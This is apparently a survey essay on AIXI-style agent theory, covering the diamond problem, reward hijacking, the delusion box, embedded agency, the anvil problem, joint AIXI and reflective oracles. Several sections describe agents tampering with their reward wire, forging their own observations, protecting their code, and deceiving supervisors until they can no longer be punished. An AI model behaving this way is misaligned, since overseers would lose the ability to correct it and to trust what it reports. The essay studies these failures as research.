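In a comment on Soares's post, jacob_cannell doubted that the diamond problem is any simpler than the problem it stands in for. He argued that diamonds are a pattern in the mind, so the programmers would have to transfer much of their own picture of the world into the machine, and could then just as well give it a better goal. He may be right about the difficulty, and AIXI provides no way to make that transfer.

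### A button for diamonds

A reward signal avoids this problem. A supervisor could press a button whenever the agent does something that seems useful for making diamond, and the programmers would know where in each percept to find the reward, whatever physicists discover. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that AIXI's goal stays well defined when physics changes, because the set of possible percepts never changes. He finds this solution unsatisfactory because people care about what an agent does to the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that.

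The two-lever example shows what happens if the agent can reach the button's wire. Lever L now stands for honest work and lever R for tampering with the wire. With the same rewards and probabilities as before, AIXI tries tampering if it has at least three cycles left, and if the tampering works, it never goes back to honest work. AIXI needs only a program that predicts more reward after some actions than others, so it can do this without a concept of cheating.

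*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually hijacks its reward. But AIXI never touches the wire if its prior gives enough weight to environment C, where one pull of R ends all reward. A supervisor could try to create this belief by punishing every attempt to hijack the reward. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that punishment would only give the agent a reason to deceive and placate its supervisors until it had a decisive advantage over them and they could no longer carry out the threat.

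### The delusion box

Other goals might be less vulnerable than reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare four agents modelled on AIXI, each of which can use a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. If the world sends observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t),$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that it has such a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider one likely.

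| Agent | What it values | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Forges those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Does not use it consistently |

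For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. So it uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. The bound is cautious because it assumes that trying a box that isn't there earns nothing.

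The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success with each cycle of delay. If it can forge the necessary observations in 3 cycles but needs 10 to reach the goal, forging is better when $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it learns nothing new about the outside world from a sequence it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an idealised version that already knows the true environment. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general AI. Such an agent stays interested in the world, but it would make diamond only if it learned something from doing so.

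The world may also be able to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the original code is a program that always gets zero reward, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. So even an agent that has taken control of its reward still needs to protect itself from the rest of the world.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal as a function of observations only, so the agent can achieve it by forging the observations. The agent's failure therefore doesn't show that every agent with a goal would delude itself.

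### Utility functions over histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which gives a number to every possible history, finite or infinite. Percepts no longer need to contain a reward. Wyeth and Hutter want a class of agents whose goals a user could specify, partly because AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They define

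$$V^\pi_{\xi,u} = \int u \, dP_{\xi^\pi}, \qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{\xi,u}.$$

Here $P_{\xi^\pi}$ is the probability distribution over histories when policy $\pi$ interacts with the universal mixture $\xi$, and the integral is the average utility under that distribution.

Requiring the utility function $u$ to be continuous guarantees that a best policy exists. Continuity means that the first $n$ cycles of an infinite history confine its utility to a range whose width shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A discounted sum of rewards qualifies, because the rewards still to come carry less and less weight. Wyeth and Hutter give an example without continuity. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle $t$ gives an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press the button at some point, but it always does better to wait one more cycle, so no policy is best.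 Here $u$ isn't continuous because even after a million cycles of waiting, the utility could still be 0 or almost 1. Continuity also rules out some ordinary goals without a deadline, such as "this light should come on at some point", unless delay reduces their value.

### The probability that nobody assigned

A semimeasure can leave some probability unassigned. The definition above treats this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and the history ends there, so $u$ needs values for finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

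On this reading, a hypothesis stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability the hypothesis gives it. The agent then values a policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows:

$$\min_{p \,\ge\, \nu^\pi} \int u \, dp.$$

For bounded utilities this minimum equals the Choquet integral, a kind of average designed for probabilities that don't add up.

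The two readings can lead the agent to act differently. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the environment stops without giving a reward. The reward in cycle $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1. If stopping is the end, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, because the agent gets nothing more after the environment stops. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 per cycle because every reward in this example is either 1 or 2. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent chooses it every time.

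If 0 is the lowest possible reward, both readings give the recursive value function that Leike and Hutter preferred. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities, as Solomonoff did, but they see no canonical way to do this.

The ignorance reading can make the value function more computable. Suppose that $u$ is continuous and never negative, and that a program can approach it from below. Then a program can also approach the pessimistic value of the best policy from below, by trying more and more policies and keeping the highest value found so far. With the death reading, this can fail if some rewards are negative. The improvement is modest, because Leike and Hutter's result on near-optimal versions of AIXI needs only limit-computable values. But the improvement could help to prove that agents such as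 AIXItl converge to the ideal, depending on how strong their proof system is. A designer who replaces reward with a utility function of this kind therefore doesn't have to accept a less computable value function.

### Goals without an upper limit

The goal "as much diamond as possible" has no upper limit, which is a problem even if the agent can count diamonds. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers utility functions over infinite sequences of percepts. It assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that these probabilities don't shrink faster than some computable rate. A prior based on program length meets both conditions. If a program can find percept sequences that guarantee a utility above any given number, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded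 below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined.

Suppose that utility is the number of diamonds shown on a display. A program that makes the display show $10^{10^{10}}$ might be 200 bits long, which gives it a weight of about $10^{-60}$. Its contribution to expected utility is then a number with about ten billion digits. Longer programs can contribute even more, because the largest number that a program of a given length can produce eventually outgrows every computable function, while the weights fall at a computable rate. The sum that defines expected utility therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. These programs can reproduce any history so far and then show their enormous numbers whatever the agent does, so neither experience nor a change of policy removes these terms.

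De Blanc suggests considering fewer environments or using certain uncomputable utility functions, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, but he thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown that, for the kind of computable utility function it considers, expected utility converges if and only if the function is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition also keeps utility bounded, because a continuous utility function can't grow without limit when there are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

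A diamond maker could assign $n$ diamonds a utility of $n/(n+N)$, which never exceeds 1, but someone has to choose the large number $N$. Going from $N$ diamonds to $2N$ raises the utility by 1/6, but going from $1{,}000N$ to $2{,}000N$ raises it by only about 1/2,000, so the agent would risk little to double an already huge stock.

### Looking for diamonds inside a hypothesis

Wyeth and Hutter's formula amounts to an unbounded solution for goals about percepts, subject to the doubts about AIXI's prior. If the goal is to see certain pictures, the formula defines an agent that pursues it. But that agent would use the delusion box, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker is also an agent with a utility function over histories. Training a network to recognise diamonds in the webcam's pictures wouldn't help, because the network's output is still a function of the pictures. Histories also include the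 agent's own actions, so $u$ could penalise tampering. But whether a robot arm's movement counts as tampering depends on what the arm is touching, and the designer would have to find that in the hypothesis too.

De Blanc compares a utility function over percepts to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's learned model of the environment. Forged pictures then have no value if the model represents them as forged. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one can fail in simpler ways, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer. That point answers the worry about accuracy, but someone still has to define utility on a model the agent has not yet learned, which for the diamond maker means writing $D$.

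De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a method for small models. The programmer writes a utility function for a model with a finite list of states, and the method translates the function when the agent adopts a new model. The translation uses two tables. One gives, for each new state, the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to, and the other does the same from old states to new ones. The method chooses the tables that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect in the original model. The predicted observations should match as well.

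He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations and then discovers that it has five. A simple search, started ten times from random values, produced this table as its best result:

| New location | Corresponding old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
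| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as it should be. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations, the same table would have given the new third location a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1. Those values are reasonable, but the original goal didn't require them, so the translation involves a small choice of the same sort as the one about carbon-14.

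De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it becomes impractical for large models. A program with only 1,000 bits of memory has $2^{1000}$ possible states. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that such changes of model pose many problems of varying difficulty. Handling a corridor with one more location than expected is presumably one of the easier problems.

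*Ontology identification* suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language in which one can look things up. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model made of variables and the causal links between them over time. Such networks can imitate any program with limited memory, so the agent would lose little generality. A utility function could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds instead of to the pictures. This is impossible when the hypothesis is an arbitrary program. But the simplest network that fits the data might simulate another program that simulates the world, and then the diamonds would be as hard to find as before.

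## Agents that are part of the world they model

The simplified diamond problem gives the agent a processor that nothing outside can interfere with. Real processors overheat, lose power and break, and a robot's arm can reach the computer that plans its movements. Rob Bensinger and Yudkowsky argue that AIXI is therefore the wrong model for any physical agent, however much computing power it has. AIXI's defenders reply that its hypotheses already cover most of what can happen to a computer.

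### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters. One of them, Alexei, is a dualistic agent like AIXI. He is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the buttons, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. He may press a button just to find out which game it is, but he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain.

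Emmy acts in the real world as an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the environment she reasons about. She has no fixed input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

Even the idea of choosing the best action becomes unclear for Emmy. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into rewards, and look for the input with the highest output. Emmy's choice is an event in the world she is modeling, and only one of her options will happen. Suppose she can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the 5, she gives taking the 10 a probability of zero, and her expected payoff given that she takes the 10 is zero divided by zero,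 which is undefined. AIXI avoids this difficulty because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to its actions.

### The anvil

Suppose that engineers somehow build AIXI, put it in control of a robot and reward it for scientific discoveries. After many successes, they let it design its own experiments. AIXI then drops an anvil on the computer it runs on to see what happens.

Bensinger discusses this thought experiment in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself, speaking also for Yudkowsky, and an invented defender of AIXI called Xia. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could learn a great deal about its own hardware, and might predict exactly what a sensor on its memory chips will show after the impact. But AIXI chooses actions on the assumption that every later action will come from the same maximisation, applied to an intact record of the past, so it would still plan as if it would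 remember everything. Bensinger can't say what AIXI would expect to see next, though it might expect more pictures of the lab, or a clearer view now that the camera is out of the way.

Xia suggests leaving the hypotheses alone and training AIXI with rewards, for example by lowering them whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger has several objections:

- Some dangers give no warning. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, where a single wrong movement is fatal.
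- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, and would ignore any danger that it expects them to overlook.
- It would notice that punishments come from hands near a button, which gives it a reason to try the cliff again when nobody is there.
- Small punishments near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom.

Xia also proposes deleting every hypothesis in which high rewards continue after clear signs of imminent death. Bensinger replies that nobody could write this rule down, because it would require a list of everything a webcam might show just before it is destroyed.

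### Programs that stop

Xia's next idea is to add programs that halt, or that print a special death symbol forever. The standard mixture already includes programs that stop printing, so AIXI assigns some probability to its percepts ending. Bensinger's more important objection is that such programs have too little weight. If a program has predicted everything so far, a version that also halts when the anvil lands needs extra instructions, and nothing in the agent's history supports them.

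Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits, so that the halting version has about a millionth of the original's weight. Another program of the same length may predict that the impact leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle. If the robot now receives 0.4 per cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1, the halting program predicts a loss of 0.4 per cycle and the other predicts a gain of 0.6. If these are the only programs that predict the anvil will make a difference, AIXI drops it, given a long enough life. If the robot receives more than 0.5 per cycle, AIXI leaves the anvil alone. The choice depends on the lengths of programs that experience has never tested, as it did with the fatal lever in environment C.

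Xia answers that a good predictor can predict an ending it has never observed. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, it should expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever. Bensinger accepts this example but doubts that a robot at the edge of a cliff will have a history that looks like a countdown. He expects a long, complicated record in which every run of zeros and every punishment has eventually ended.

Xia then points out that AIXI considers all computable hypotheses, including a program that reasons about bodies and anvils just as Bensinger does. If that program predicts better than the others, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger replies that a simpler program can match it on past observations and still predict something else after the impact. This is a problem only for fatal events, because a single survivable accident, such as a blow that cuts off the camera for a minute, would rule out many of the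 programs that had predicted uninterrupted pictures.

### Bridge hypotheses

Suppose one of AIXI's programs simulates a whole workshop, including the robot, and prints what the robot's camera records. The program may correctly predict that the anvil will crush both the computer and the camera, but it still needs a rule for what to print afterwards. It might print black pictures, switch to another camera or stop, and the pictures so far fit all three equally well.

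A bridge hypothesis is a rule that connects physical states with an agent's experience. Bensinger objects that AIXI has a single rigid bridge hypothesis, which identifies its percepts with whatever the program prints. AIXI therefore can't work out which part of the simulated workshop is itself. He would prefer to combine a prior over simple, lawful universes with a prior over simple bridge hypotheses about where the agent's computations take place. An agent that located itself in a certain chip could watch an anvil destroy a similar chip and conclude that its own experiences would end if an anvil destroyed its chip.

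The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, whom Filan interviewed in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, after which a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, because describing one particular camera in terms of particles and fields takes an enormous amount of information, and there is no reason to expect the laws of physics to depend on it. For an agent whose hypotheses are about its own percepts, "all pixels are black" is a very short condition, so the hypothesis loses little weight. AIXI would make at most a few wrong predictions about the towel, but a similar hypothesis about the anvil could lead it to destroy itself.

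Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that bridge hypotheses would do any better. Bensinger concedes that his proposal is informal and that the worry is reasonable. He thinks a better method must exist, because people don't drop anvils on their heads. But this is weak evidence, since pain may explain their caution just as well as self-knowledge does. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, although they know they have bodies.

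### Damage as part of the environment

An anonymous specialist on AIXI, whose reply Bensinger published, rejected most of the criticism. The specialist saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving the same black picture forever with the same low or neutral reward. A program can produce the black pictures, so AIXI already considers this possibility. Like any other learner, AIXI may still drop the anvil before it has learned that this is a bad idea.

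The specialist treated damage and tampering in the same way. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, the command to move the left arm moves the right arm instead. This is just another environment, which AIXI can learn from what it sees. The same applies to altered sensors, as long as a program could carry out the alteration. If no program could, AIXI would be helpless, but so would a computable agent. The specialist added that teaching AIXI about danger might be easier than raising a teenager, because AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from it.

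This reply is convincing about what AIXI can represent. "After the anvil lands, my commands do nothing and my reward is zero" is a computable hypothesis. If it has enough weight before the anvil falls, AIXI will avoid the anvil, whether or not it represents the computer underneath as itself. But the specialist relies on careful teaching to give the hypothesis that weight.

Upgrades are harder to account for. The specialist said AIXI's chip needs none because it already computes the uncomputable. A real machine can only approximate AIXI, and could gain a lot from a faster processor. But if it plans as AIXI does, it already assumes its future choices will be the best possible, so it expects no benefit from one. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares considers taking AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, and connecting its output to its own source code. He objects that the result would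 no longer be AIXItl. A commenter replied that it would be AIXItl for at least one step, but expected it to replace itself with something useless because it would start without a good model of self-modification. The commenter thought any agent without detailed initial knowledge of its environment would have this problem.

### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats the missing probability of a semimeasure as the agent's chance of dying and makes part of the specialist's argument precise. For any environment that may stop responding, it constructs another that, from the point where the original would stop, sends a special death percept with a reward of 0 in every cycle. Every policy has the same value in both environments, so AIXI acts as if death were a permanent state with zero reward, even though nobody has programmed a concept of death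 into it.

This makes its attitude to death depend on the scale of rewards. An agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death if all rewards are positive, and seeks such an action if they are all negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the 0.4 from lever L into −0.6 but leaves the value of death at 0, so dying becomes better than pulling L. The paper tentatively suggests making all rewards negative as a safety device, so that the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. It also acknowledges that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in other ways.

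An agent that has to learn about its environment can also become too confident of its survival. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same percepts, except that under one the agent has a 1 per cent chance of dying in each cycle and under the other it has none. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis, relative to the safe one, by 0.99. If the safe hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, it starts with 1/1,024 of the risky one's weight, but the weights are equal after about 690 cycles. After 1,380 cycles, the agent estimates its risk of death per cycle at about 0.001 per cent. If the true risk is 1 per cent, only about one agent in a million survives that long, and it underestimates its risk by a factor of about a thousand.

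The paper proves that AIXI's estimate of its immediate chance of death falls to zero in this way in any computable environment, however risky, as long as the agent lives. No experience can correct the estimate, because the only event that would count against it is the agent's death. The result covers only the actions that AIXI takes. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, AIXI may never jump and never lose its belief that jumping would kill it.

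These theorems counter the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own end. They don't establish any connection between a program that stops printing and a crushed computer, and the interpretation in terms of ignorance in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* remains an alternative.

### Recomputing one's own choices

Bensinger also says that AIXI can't take seriously the idea that something might alter its reasoning. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, mentions Wyeth's argument that carefully defining AIXI's off-policy behaviour, meaning what it does after actions it would not have chosen, may solve the problem in practice. In the series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth aims to make the informal criticisms of AIXI rigorous and expects to find fixes for many of the problems they raise.

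Suppose engineers attach electrodes to AIXI's computer. AIXI's formula selects lever L in each of four cycles, but in the third cycle a current makes the robot's arm pull R. The usual extension of AIXI takes the recorded actions L, L, R, L as given, so it doesn't treat the R as evidence about how the environment works. Wyeth's version uses its percepts, instead of the record, to work out what the formula would have chosen in each cycle, and gets L, L, L, L. But the camera shows the arm pulling R in the third cycle. This rules out the hypothesis that the arm always pulls the selected lever, and hypotheses in which current in the computer makes the arm pull a different lever gain weight.

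Wyeth proves that when something tampers with its actions, this version earns the same expected reward that ordinary AIXI would earn if the tampering were part of its environment. He concludes that after some harmless tampering, the agent would learn how physical interference with its computer affects the arm, and would expect an anvil to cause permanent interference. It would then avoid the anvil without believing that the computer produces its choices.

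The theorem about tampering is sound, but the conclusion about the anvil is informal. It depends on engineers carrying out the right experiments first, and on how much weight the prior gives to the generalisation from small currents to heavy anvils. A practical approximation also couldn't work out exactly what the ideal formula would have chosen. Wyeth suggests that such an agent might see its own earlier mistakes as tampering and seek more computing power to reduce it, but he hasn't been able to prove this. He accepts that AIXI is dualist, and adds that the standard training of language models doesn't address the issue either.

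### Joint AIXI

A direct way to remove the boundary between agent and environment is to let the same hypotheses predict both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this idea in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They note that people usually assumed it would fail, but that nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the Solomonoff prior $M$ to the whole history as one sequence. After history $h$ and action $a$, the probability of percept $e$ is

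$$M(e \mid h\,a) = \frac{M(h\,a\,e)}{M(h\,a)}.$$

The agent then plans with these probabilities as AIXI does with its own. $M$ gives every finite sequence some weight, so the denominator is never zero and joint AIXI can evaluate actions it is very unlikely to take.

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the world, even before the percept arrives. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In the first, the agent pulls lever R with probability 0.9, and R gives a reward of 1. In the second, it pulls R with probability 0.1, and R gives a reward of 0. Lever L gives 0.6 in both. With one cycle left, AIXI assigns R an expected reward of 0.5 and chooses L. Joint AIXI assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9 if it pulls R, because that hypothesis made pulling R more likely. R then has an expected reward of 0.9, so joint AIXI chooses it. Philosophers call this evidential decision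 theory. AIXI instead follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action brings about.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in perhaps the simplest possible environment. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, the environment returns the same digit as the reward, and the agent observes nothing else. AIXI learns this quickly, because dominance keeps the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts above a fixed level.

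Joint AIXI can fail to learn the copying environment, in which each reward repeats the action before it. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that for some sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before, the Solomonoff prior's probability for the repeated digit doesn't converge to 1. The actions and rewards in the copying environment form sequences of this kind. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward therefore falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If the probability is 0.9 each time, the product of the probabilities drops below 0.1 after 22 such cycles and keeps falling towards zero.

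No program can generate the actions in this sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider such actions because an agent that maximises over the universal mixture is harder to compute than its hypotheses. Joint AIXI therefore may not have a correct hypothesis about its own behaviour. They let an adversary choose the actions, as the worst case.

### Rescaling the probabilities

Joint AIXI does learn to copy if it uses Solomonoff's rescaling. Suppose the correct percept has a probability of 0.6, the wrong one has 0.001, and the remaining 0.399 is unassigned. Rescaling raises the correct percept's probability to 0.998.

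Wyeth and Hutter prove that with rescaling, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class that keeps responding, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Together, the two theorems show that the original version also comes to give the wrong percept almost no probability compared with the correct one, but infinitely often leaves a substantial amount of probability unassigned. If missing probability means death, the probability of death that joint AIXI assigns in the copying environment may never converge to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's does as it survives.

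The positive result doesn't limit the total error, so learning could be extremely slow. It also doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to them, but leave the question open.

They also don't know what happens when joint AIXI chooses its own actions. It may never produce the sequences on which it fails, in which case it could learn well without rescaling. It may also act badly for other reasons. The results concern prediction and don't establish whether joint AIXI would protect its computer.

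Another version would turn each hypothesis about the whole history into an environment before mixing them. Actions would then no longer change a hypothesis's weight, which would depend only on how well the hypothesis had predicted the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, up to a constant factor, so the agent would learn to copy for the same reason AIXI does. But the mixture is harder to compute, because it relies on conditional probabilities that a program may not be able to approach from below.

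For the original charge against AIXI, the position is as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds that contain AIXI itself | Proved for worlds that always respond |
| AIXI can't represent the end of its percepts | Answered, since its mixture includes environments that stop |
| AIXI can't learn that something is tampering with its actions | Answered for computable tampering, if AIXI recomputes its past choices |
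| AIXI would destroy its own computer | Informal, and dependent on its prior and training |
| AIXI wouldn't see the value of improving its own reasoning | Informal |
| Predicting actions and percepts together fails | Proved for some adversarial actions without rescaling, false for deterministic environments with it, and open for the agent's own actions |
| Bridge hypotheses would work better | Informal |

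Researchers have also built agents that can include themselves among their hypotheses. Some use reflective oracles, while an agent called Self-AIXI uses a separate prior over its own policy. These agents are still fairly close to AIXI.

### Giving up the boundary

Orseau and Ring went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which describes several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The machine's rules apply to those bits as they do to the rest of the tape, so an anvil or an upgrade can overwrite them.

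Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embedded agency, but they doubt its usefulness as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. If the agent has no separate actions, the designer's only decision is which bits to write at the start, and the best choice may depend on engineering details of a particular world. Kosoy told Filan that the proposal had problems and was never widely taken up.

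Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, developed with Alexander Appel, starts from the problem that the true world may not be among an agent's hypotheses. In her example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a simple rule, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the prior includes. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn the simple rule because the odd bits distort the weights of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI may fail in the same way, with its actions as the odd bits and its percepts as the even ones.

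In Kosoy's theory, as when missing probability is interpreted as ignorance, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its lowest expected value across the set. A hypothesis can therefore specify the rule for the even bits and leave the odd bits unconstrained. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least this worst-case value.

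Under physicalism, each hypothesis instead describes the universe from outside, without singling out the agent's percepts. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. It should expect to perceive the inputs that the code receives there, and it can mostly ignore universes where the code never runs. This lets the agent find itself in the world without a separate bridge rule for every camera. The method wouldn't work for AIXI, which has no source code to look for because no program computes it.

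## Agents that must predict their equals, or themselves

When two AIXI agents meet, each assumes a computable opponent and neither is one, so the theorems about AIXI's learning don't apply.

Game theorists met the same difficulty before AIXI existed. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat a game forever end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy. The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to the policies the others actually follow. Those policies are best replies to the players' beliefs about each other's policies, so the *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

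For a long time people knew only tiny classes with this property. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The class contains the policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that policy is also in the class.

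In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break the property. After both players have defected, a patient player who believes the other plays tit-for-tat should cooperate once to restore mutual cooperation. Neither tit-for-tat nor any of the original policies would do this.

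One could add the missing policy to the class, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the additions may never end. The larger class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, which may then be missing too. Admitting every possible policy at once doesn't help either, because there are uncountably many and no useful prior covers them all.

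### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each can predict the other's choice exactly. If player 1 is going to show heads, player 2 foresees this and shows tails. But player 1 foresees that and shows tails too, so player 2 should show heads. None of the four pairs of choices is stable, because in each the loser would have done better to switch.

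If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, neither makes a choice, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley expects him to think.

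The only stable outcome is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. But a player who maximises expected reward has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.51, player 1 should show heads every time. Each player must therefore predict that the other will show heads with probability exactly 1/2. Both players are then indifferent between heads and tails, so something other than expected reward has to determine how they choose.

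### An oracle for machines that consult it

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 to model agents that must predict their equals or themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. A halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, because a program that could consult it could look up what it was going to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it is allowed to answer some questions at random.

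A query consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. The machine can use random bits and may query the same oracle. Roughly, the query asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. If $\lambda(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda(0\mid x)$ are the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0, Leike and colleagues require that

$$\lambda(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is yes}, \qquad \lambda(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is no}.$$

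In all other cases the oracle may answer as it likes, including at random.

A machine can ask a reflective oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the machine outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold where the oracle is allowed to randomise. Every reflective oracle must answer yes to this query with probability 1/2.

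The same reasoning solves matching pennies. Player 1 asks whether player 2 shows heads with probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and does the opposite. If player 1 favoured heads, player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would then have to show tails too. If player 1 favoured tails, the same contradiction would arise in reverse. The only consistent answers make both players choose each side half the time.

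To see why consistent answers exist, take a machine that makes one query about itself, with threshold $p$, and always outputs 0 or 1. Let $f(q)$ be the probability that it outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes with probability $q$.

- If $f(0) \le p$, the oracle can always answer no.
- If $f(1) \ge p$, it can always answer yes.
- Otherwise $f(0)$ is above $p$ and $f(1)$ is below it. Since $f$ is continuous, some $q$ in between gives $f(q) = p$ exactly, and there the oracle may randomise.

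With infinitely many machines that make queries about one another, a general fixed-point theorem replaces this argument.

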